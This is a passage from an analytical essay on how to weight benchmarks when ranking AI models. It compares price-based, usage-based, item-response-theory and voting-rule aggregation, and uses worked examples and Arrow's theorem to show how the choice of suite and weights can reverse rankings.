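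Whether to select areas by GDP or by expected benefit from AI depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking how much of today's work AI could do would prefer GDPval's approach, while someone tracking the most advanced models might prefer SemiAnalysis's.

### Counting tasks, prices and spending

A company's weight in the market is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The benchmarks above have a price for each job but no count of how many similar jobs the economy buys, which would be the equivalent of the number of shares. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, posted one advertisement for each of 43 categories of work, so the number of projects in a category depends on who replied and whose work passed the checks, not on how much clients spend. Weighting by price alone is closer to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which weights each company by the price of one share.

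A small invented suite shows that this can matter. Models V and W attempt ten jobs.

| Kind of job | Price | Jobs in the suite | V completes | W completes | Jobs clients buy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short translation | $50 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 100,000 |
| Financial spreadsheet | $400 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Building design | $4,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 500 |

V completes seven jobs and W five, so V ranks first by number of jobs. W ranks first by dollars earned, with $4,900 to V's $1,050, but its lead comes entirely from one building design.

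Now suppose we weight each kind of job by total spending. Clients spend $5 million a year on translations and $2 million on each of the other two. If each model kept its success rates across the whole market, V could do five-sixths of the translations and two-thirds of the spreadsheets, worth $5.5 million, and W could do work worth $5 million. V is first again because clients buy so many of the cheap jobs that multiplying by quantity undoes the effect of price.

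Spending is the better analogue of market value, but it is harder to measure. Weighting by spending also relies heavily on the sample, because W's one success in building design is counted as if W could do every building design in the market.

### Prices that fall as models improve

Suppose V becomes widely available and translators start using it, so the price of a short translation drops to $10. If clients buy the same number as before, they now spend only $1 million on translations. V could then do $2.2 million of the work in a $5 million market, and W could do $3.7 million. W takes first place, although neither model has changed. V's score falls from 61 percent of the market to 43 percent because its use lowered the price of the work it does best.

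W ranks higher once the price drops below $40. But if lower prices led clients to buy many more translations, spending might not fall and V could stay ahead. Their ranking would then depend on how much demand for translation responds to its price, which has nothing to do with either model's ability.

GDPval gives an idea of how far prices could fall. The average published task cost $361 when a professional did it. GPT-5 cost 474 times less, or under a dollar, plus $86 for an expert's time to check the result. At GPT-5's success rate, trying the model first and redoing its failures by hand would lower the average cost only to about $307. With a model that always succeeded, the cost would be about $87, three-quarters less than the professional's. If prices followed costs, an index that used current prices would then cut the weight on such tasks by about three-quarters, and the tasks that models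 still failed would gradually make up most of the index.

A fall in a share's price also reduces its weight in the market portfolio, but that is not a problem there because the portfolio is meant to contain whatever investors own at today's prices.

Index builders can avoid the problem by freezing the prices. The Remote Labor Index does this, since it uses what each freelancer reported for the original job and makes no adjustment for inflation. The weights are then stable, but they describe a labour market that AI may since have changed. Mazeika and colleagues track the change separately with a measure they call autoflation:

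autoflation = 1 − (cost of all the projects with the cheapest successful method for each ÷ cost with freelancers alone)

For example, if ten projects cost $200 each and AI can do three of them acceptably for $20 each, the total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,460 and autoflation is 27 percent. The measure takes the cheapest result from any agent, so it doesn't rank the agents. An analyst could calculate it for one model at a time, though, and the result would include running costs, which the automation rate leaves out.

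### What pay leaves out

Wages and prices depend on both how much people need a job done and how many people can do it. Under GDPval's method, an hour of a lawyer's work is worth more than an hour of a nurse's. If a country made it harder to qualify as a lawyer, legal fees would rise and so would the weight on legal tasks, even if nobody needed more legal help. That weight is correct for a company estimating how much it could save on staff, because scarce skills cost more, but it is a poor guide to which model is more capable or would do more good.

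An index weighted by payments would give no weight to using AI for unpaid work, such as when parents help with homework or relatives fill in each other's forms. An analyst could value homework help at a tutor's hourly rate, but that would be an appraisal, like the property valuations that Doeswijk and Swinkels avoided when measuring the market portfolio.

Harmful abilities are a more serious gap. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons. A government that monitors dangerous capabilities would want to weight these areas heavily, but weights based on freelance prices would be almost zero. Somebody choosing a model for schools might even prefer a negative weight. Dominance would then no longer protect a model's rank, because a higher score on a test could lower it.

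Prices also don't determine how to grade the work. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, the ranking of two models depends on the grading method, even though the projects and their economic value stay the same. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1 percent to 61.2 percent when graders use a checklist, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1,800 to 1,785 on the Elo rating.

The most basic difficulty is that users want different things. In the CAPM, the same mix of risky assets suits every investor, however cautious, but no such result exists for AI users. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch's separate scores for the two subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If an index weighted these subjects by what employers spend on them, software would count for far more, and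 the ranking would suit a software company better than a mathematician. Anthropic suggests that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, even though Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects.

### Weighting by use

An index could instead weight each kind of task by how often people give it to AI. This would include unpaid uses and supply the quantities that price weights lack. It is also the closest match to the market portfolio, because it adds up all users' tasks as that portfolio adds up all investors' holdings.

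A usage-weighted score on representative tests is the share of today's tasks that would succeed if everyone used the same model. But the model with the highest score may be the wrong choice for many users. Suppose 70 percent of tasks are writing and 30 percent are coding. One model succeeds at 90 percent of writing tasks and 50 percent of coding tasks, and another at 80 and 70 percent. The first ranks higher, with a score of 78 to the second's 77, yet every programmer would do better with the second. Black's proof works because a sum of efficient portfolios is itself efficient for all investors, but a sum of users' tasks has no similar property.

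The weights also depend on how use is counted. If an office sends a model 990 short questions of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word) and ten coding jobs of a million tokens each, coding makes up 1 percent of requests but 91 percent of tokens. Counting tokens would make the weights depend on how wordy the models are. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on the nine tests of the Intelligence Index, which O’Shei puts at almost four times the median for competing models. If people switched to it for coding, the measured importance of coding would rise even if they asked for no more code.

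Usage data are also a lagging indicator of AI's economic effects, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. People mostly use AI for what it can already do. In 2025 the best agent failed more than 97 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so few clients would have relied on AI for such work, and usage weights would have given that work little importance. By November 2026 a model could do two-fifths of those projects, but an index weighted by 2025 usage would have largely missed the change.

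## Can statistics or voting rules settle the weights?

Prices and usage figures come from outside the test suite, but two other kinds of method need only the scores. Statistical models estimate each AI model's ability, and voting rules treat each benchmark as a voter. These methods solve problems such as missing scores and incompatible scales, but the ranking still depends on the choice of tests. Statistical models give the most weight to whatever most of the tests have in common. Under a voting rule, adding a second coding test adds another vote for the best coding model.

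### Ability, difficulty and slope

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams. A mark of 60 percent on a hard exam may reflect more ability than 80 percent on an easy one, so the theory estimates the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the standard formula to AI models and benchmarks:

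expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on that benchmark. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. For example, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model whose ability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

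The ability term is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best predict all the known scores. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on an old test and 30 percent on a new one with a similar slope. The new test must be harder, so a second model that took only the new test and also scored 30 percent gets about the same ability as the first. Epoch can therefore compare models that share few tests, which a plain average cannot do fairly. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included.

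The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which does not change the models' order. Every other model gets a 90 percent interval for its position relative to those two. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the current fitting method.

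### The weights inside a fitted scale

Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand. Epoch's formula has no visible weights, but a little algebra reveals them. Take the textbook case, in which each benchmark has the same number of pass-or-fail questions and its slope and difficulty are already known. The most likely ability for a model is then the one at which

sum of (slope × actual score) = sum of (slope × expected score)

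The right-hand side rises with ability, so if several models took the same tests, ranking them by fitted ability is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of their scores, with the slopes as weights. A percentage point on ARC-AGI counts about 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML. Epoch's version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. As with any positive weights, a model cannot rank below one it dominates if both took the same tests.

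The slopes and noise levels are also estimated from the scores. A benchmark gets a steep slope and low noise if its results closely follow the estimated ability, and that estimate mainly reflects what most of the benchmarks have in common. This can make a fitted scale depend more on the suite than a plain average does.

Suppose a suite has three coding tests and one mathematics test. Across many models, the coding tests have correlations of 0.9 with one another and 0.3 with mathematics. In the simplest linear version of the method, each test's weight is proportional to

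r ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the test's correlation with the ability that all the tests share. Here r is 0.95 for each coding test and 0.32 for mathematics, so mathematics gets about 1 percent of the total weight, compared with 25 percent in a plain average.

Suppose Model J beats Model K by half a standard deviation on every coding test, and K beats J by two standard deviations on every mathematics test.

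| Suite | Leader with equal weights | Leader on the fitted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Three coding tests, one mathematics test | K | J |
| One coding test, three mathematics tests | K | K |

Changing the suite reverses the two models' ranking on the fitted scale but not in the plain average. The example is extreme, because the three tests of the same subject are nearly duplicates, but the problem is real. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones practically doubles its weight. It suggests fitting the scale to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks don't publish results in that form.

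Ho and colleagues also think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If it does, "general capability" leans the same way.

### Epoch's own checks

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates the models' abilities using only the benchmarks in one subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed by three points on software engineering alone. A purely statistical method therefore produces either order, depending on which tests the analyst includes.

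Ho and colleagues tested an earlier version of the scale, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They dropped a random selection of benchmarks, refitted the scale and repeated this 100 times. The median estimate of the best models' rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95 percent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but not evidence about the order of the models, since the trend can stay the same while the leading models change places.

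In a second check, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results AI companies had publicised with other benchmarks. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so they found no significant sign of gaming. But the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. If gaming had raised one developer's models by 0.12 units and its rivals' by nothing, several of the ten could have changed places.

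The index also follows some of its benchmarks much more closely than others. Epoch AI found that the index's correlations with its benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, which differ on almost any task.

The published intervals are probably too narrow to cover the uncertainty from the choice of suite. The fit treats a model's departures from its expected scores as independent across benchmarks. If a model is unusually good at coding and does better than expected on five coding tests, the fit counts those results as five separate pieces of evidence for general ability.

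### A second ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that a single ability doesn't explain. It used principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half the variation and resembles general capability, since its main weights were all positive and fairly even.

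The second component was borderline significant compared with components from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so the analysis filled the gaps with scores from similar models, which may have made the patterns look neater than they are.

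There are two explanations for the dominant first component. One underlying ability may govern performance on most tasks, in which case any broad suite would measure roughly the same thing and the choice of tests would matter little. Or developers may improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. In that case, a developer with different priorities could produce a model that the general scale ranks badly for no good reason. Epoch's post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still includes this question.

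Publishing two abilities for each model would describe the scores better. But if J is ahead on one and K on the other, somebody still has to weight the two to decide which model ranks first. A similar problem arose in finance when several factors replaced the single market proxy. Lehmann and Modest extracted their factors from how shares moved together, and fund rankings depended on the extraction method. A statistical factor describes what varies together, which may have little to do with what a user needs.

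### One benchmark, one vote

A voting rule uses only the order of the models on each benchmark. Stanford's HELM suite, for example, ranks models by their mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the other models across all tasks. The scale of the scores then doesn't matter, because doubling every coding score or converting a rating to a percentage doesn't change the order on any benchmark.

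It does not remove the problem of weights. In the earlier example of four models, A is best at coding, B is best at mathematics and knowledge, D is second on every test and C is last. The Borda count, which ranks models in the same order as the mean win rate, gives a model three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third.

| Suite | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
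| Coding, mathematics, knowledge | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Two identical coding tests, mathematics, knowledge | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Three identical coding tests, mathematics, knowledge | 11 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

Adding copies of the coding test moves A from third place to first. An analyst could instead give each subject one vote, however many tests it has, but would then have to decide what counts as a subject.

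Voting also discards the size of each win. B's eight-point lead over A on knowledge counts as much as a lead of a tenth of a point would, even though the smaller lead could easily be luck.

There are many voting rules, and they can rank the same models differently. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes eight and compares several with the plain average. Among 30 entries on GLUE, a suite of language tests, every rule compared picked the same winner as the average, but the human baseline rose by up to 13 places, partly because people were the best at several tasks. On SuperGLUE, its harder successor, three rules picked a different winner from the average. One counts first places, another gives 1 point for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the third counts head-to-head wins minus losses.

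Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations between whole rankings, but at least one of these figures must be wrong. They give a Kendall's tau of 0.24 between the Borda-count and average rankings on SuperGLUE. Both rankings put the same five of the 22 entries at the top and the same seven at the bottom, so tau must be at least about 0.34. The disagreement about the winner is better evidence that the choice of rule matters.

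### Arrow's theorem

Under a voting rule, adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose R beats S on three tests and S beats R on two, so R leads. The developer of S then releases T, a weaker version that loses to S on every test. On the three tests that R wins, the order is R, S, T. On the other two, it is S, T, R. With two points for first place and one for second, R gets 6 points, S gets 7 and T gets 2. S now leads, although neither R nor S has changed.

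This is one form of a general difficulty that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With at least two benchmarks and three models, no rule based only on rankings can meet all these conditions for every possible combination of rankings:

- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles, where a cycle means that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- It places one model above another whenever every benchmark does.
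- It does not simply copy one benchmark and ignore the rest.
- Its order for two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two.

The Borda count fails the last condition. Deciding each pair of models by majority meets it but can produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a formal logic test, where the voters are three measures of performance. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. No ranking of the three models agrees with all these majorities. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three measures in 57 subjects and found cycles in 51 of the subjects.

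They also found that adding a model reversed the order of other models in 44 of the 57 subjects. On a world history test, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus was third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, moved Claude down to fifth.

How often new entries change the order of two existing ones depends on the rule. Rofin and colleagues started with two random GLUE entries and added the rest one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times on average under the Borda count, about three times under the rule that counts head-to-head wins and losses, and never under the plain average.

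Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average because the average uses the scores themselves, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. It can change them if the builder rescales each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, since the new model may set a new minimum or maximum. Fitted scales can also shift. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI may change slightly when new data arrive, even if the model's own scores have not changed.

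### Diverse suites and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt asked how much such changes could disturb real rankings. They scored each suite's diversity from 0, when all its tests rank the models identically, to 1, when the tests' rankings are unrelated. They searched for the changes that would reorder the models most without altering which model was better on any test. For the three of the seven suites that average scores, including the 2023 version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, they replaced correct answers with random ones, as described earlier.

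| Suite | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, top 100 models | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

The more diverse suites were less stable. Diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96 when three reference cases were included. Two of these were artificial extremes, a single test repeated 100 times and a suite of random scores, which probably raised the correlation.

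Zhang and Hardt allowed their search to randomise about 99 percent of a test's answers. They call such changes irrelevant, but few people would say that of a change that practically removes the test from the average. Their result is better read as a measure of how far a ranking can move when the weights can be almost anything. The more useful figures come from a milder version, in which at least half of every test's answers had to stay correct. Under that limit, the Open LLM Leaderboard still had 13 percent of its pairs reversed, and one model moved 45 percent of the way along the list.

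Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven suites that rank by win rate, then added selected weaker ones. Diversity and instability were again correlated (0.61). On more than half the suites, some model moved at least half the length of the list. But seven of the suites tested just 26 image generators each, so their top fifth is about five models, and half the length of the list is only two places.

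A builder can easily make a ranking stable by repeating one test, so a stable ranking is not necessarily a good one. A builder who wants a suite to cover many abilities has to accept that its ranking will be more sensitive to the weights.

### When the impossibility lifts

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may not produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues test for three patterns that guarantee a majority ranking without cycles. The first two guarantee this as long as the number of voters is odd.

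The most familiar pattern is single-peakedness, which means that we can arrange the models in a line so that each voter has one favourite and ranks the models on either side of it lower the further away they are. Such a line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. On a test about human ageing, the voters are accuracy, speed and brevity. Each puts a different model first, but the three models fit on such a line. The middle one, a version of GPT-4, beats each of the others by two votes to one.

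The second pattern holds if every group of three or more models can be split into two blocks so that every voter ranks one block entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which block is better. In the third pattern, near-consensus, any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures on HELM's version of MMLU. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5 percent of the combinations. The result depended heavily on the measures:

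| Measures used | Combinations | Single-peaked in all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 415 | 99.0% |
| At least one of speed and brevity | 3,071 | 33.1% |

The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so they were bound to agree. The patterns therefore hold most reliably when measures already agree, which is when a voting rule is least needed. But the patterns are sufficient, not necessary, for majorities to produce a ranking without cycles. Majorities did so in 93.7 percent of all the cases for single subjects, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings. Even when the measures were speed, brevity and only one measure of accuracy, the figure was 80.8 percent.

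These results may not carry over to a large leaderboard. The voters were measures of performance on one subject, not separate benchmarks, and the randomly chosen groups had only three to five models. The patterns became rarer as the groups got larger. In a second collection, OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the three conditions, although 40 still gave a complete ranking.

When majorities do not give a complete ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other model. There was one for another 21 of the OpenML datasets. If there is none, they suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats all the models outside it. The shortlist was shorter than the full list for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

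Even when majority voting produces a consistent ranking, it does not settle the weights. The four-model example is single-peaked when the models are ordered A, D, B, C, and the majority ranking on the original three tests is B, D, A, C. With three identical coding tests, the example is still single-peaked, but the majority ranking becomes A, D, B, C. Gordienko and colleagues show when votes combine into a consistent ranking, but this does not determine which tests should get a vote.

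### Reporting results without agreed weights

An index builder can publish a lot without claiming to know the right weights. The next table shows four kinds of report on the original three tests.

| Report | Result |
|---|---|
| Dominance | A, B and D each dominate C; no other pair is settled |
| Possible ranks under any weights | A 1–3, B 1–3, D 2–3, C 4 |
| Possible ranks if each test has 30–40% of the weight | A 1–2, B 1–2, D 3, C 4 |
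| Leader without coding, without mathematics, without knowledge | B, A, A |
| Order for a software team (60% coding, 20% each for the others) | A, D, B, C |

Readers can use a list of dominated models to rule out options for any use the tests cover. Making the list requires no judgement about weights, but it does require every model's score on every test. The list leaves most comparisons between leading models unresolved, and it gets shorter as the suite grows, because each new test is another chance for the weaker model in a pair to score higher.

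A range of ranks shows how much of the order depends on the weights. Here, keeping each weight between 30 and 40 percent settles third and fourth place but not first. People who disagree on an exact weight for coding may well agree on limits like these. But someone still has to choose the limits, and a builder who wants the index to look stable can make them narrow. A model may also get its best rank under only a small fraction of the permitted weightings, so it helps to publish what share of them gives each rank.

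Leaving out each test in turn needs no new data and identifies the tests that a lead depends on. The method can miss a dependence on a group of similar tests. In the suite with three identical coding tests, A leads the plain average after an analyst removes any single test, but B leads after all three coding tests are removed. Also removing whole subjects would catch this. Neither check can show the effect of a test that the suite never included, such as the translation test that would put C first.

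None of these reports accounts for the limited number of questions in each test. Gordienko and colleagues did so by repeatedly resampling the existing questions. Where the original majorities had given a ranking without cycles, the same model won in 87 percent of the new samples on average, but the whole order stayed the same in only 76 percent. A builder could recalculate the rank ranges in each new sample, but the resulting ranges would be wider.

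A ranking for a stated use gives a buyer the most direct answer. BenchHub can rank models for a legal chatbot, for example, and Epoch lets visitors to its website design their own version of the ECI. Such rankings are worthwhile because a model can be stronger in one subject than in another. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have mostly scored above their general index on software and below it on mathematics. However, each use needs enough relevant tests, and a subset gives noisier estimates than the full suite. Epoch requires a minimum of only two benchmarks in a subject.

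Separate rankings for each use also give developers more chances to claim first place. A publisher can limit this by describing the uses and setting the weights for each use before the scores come in.
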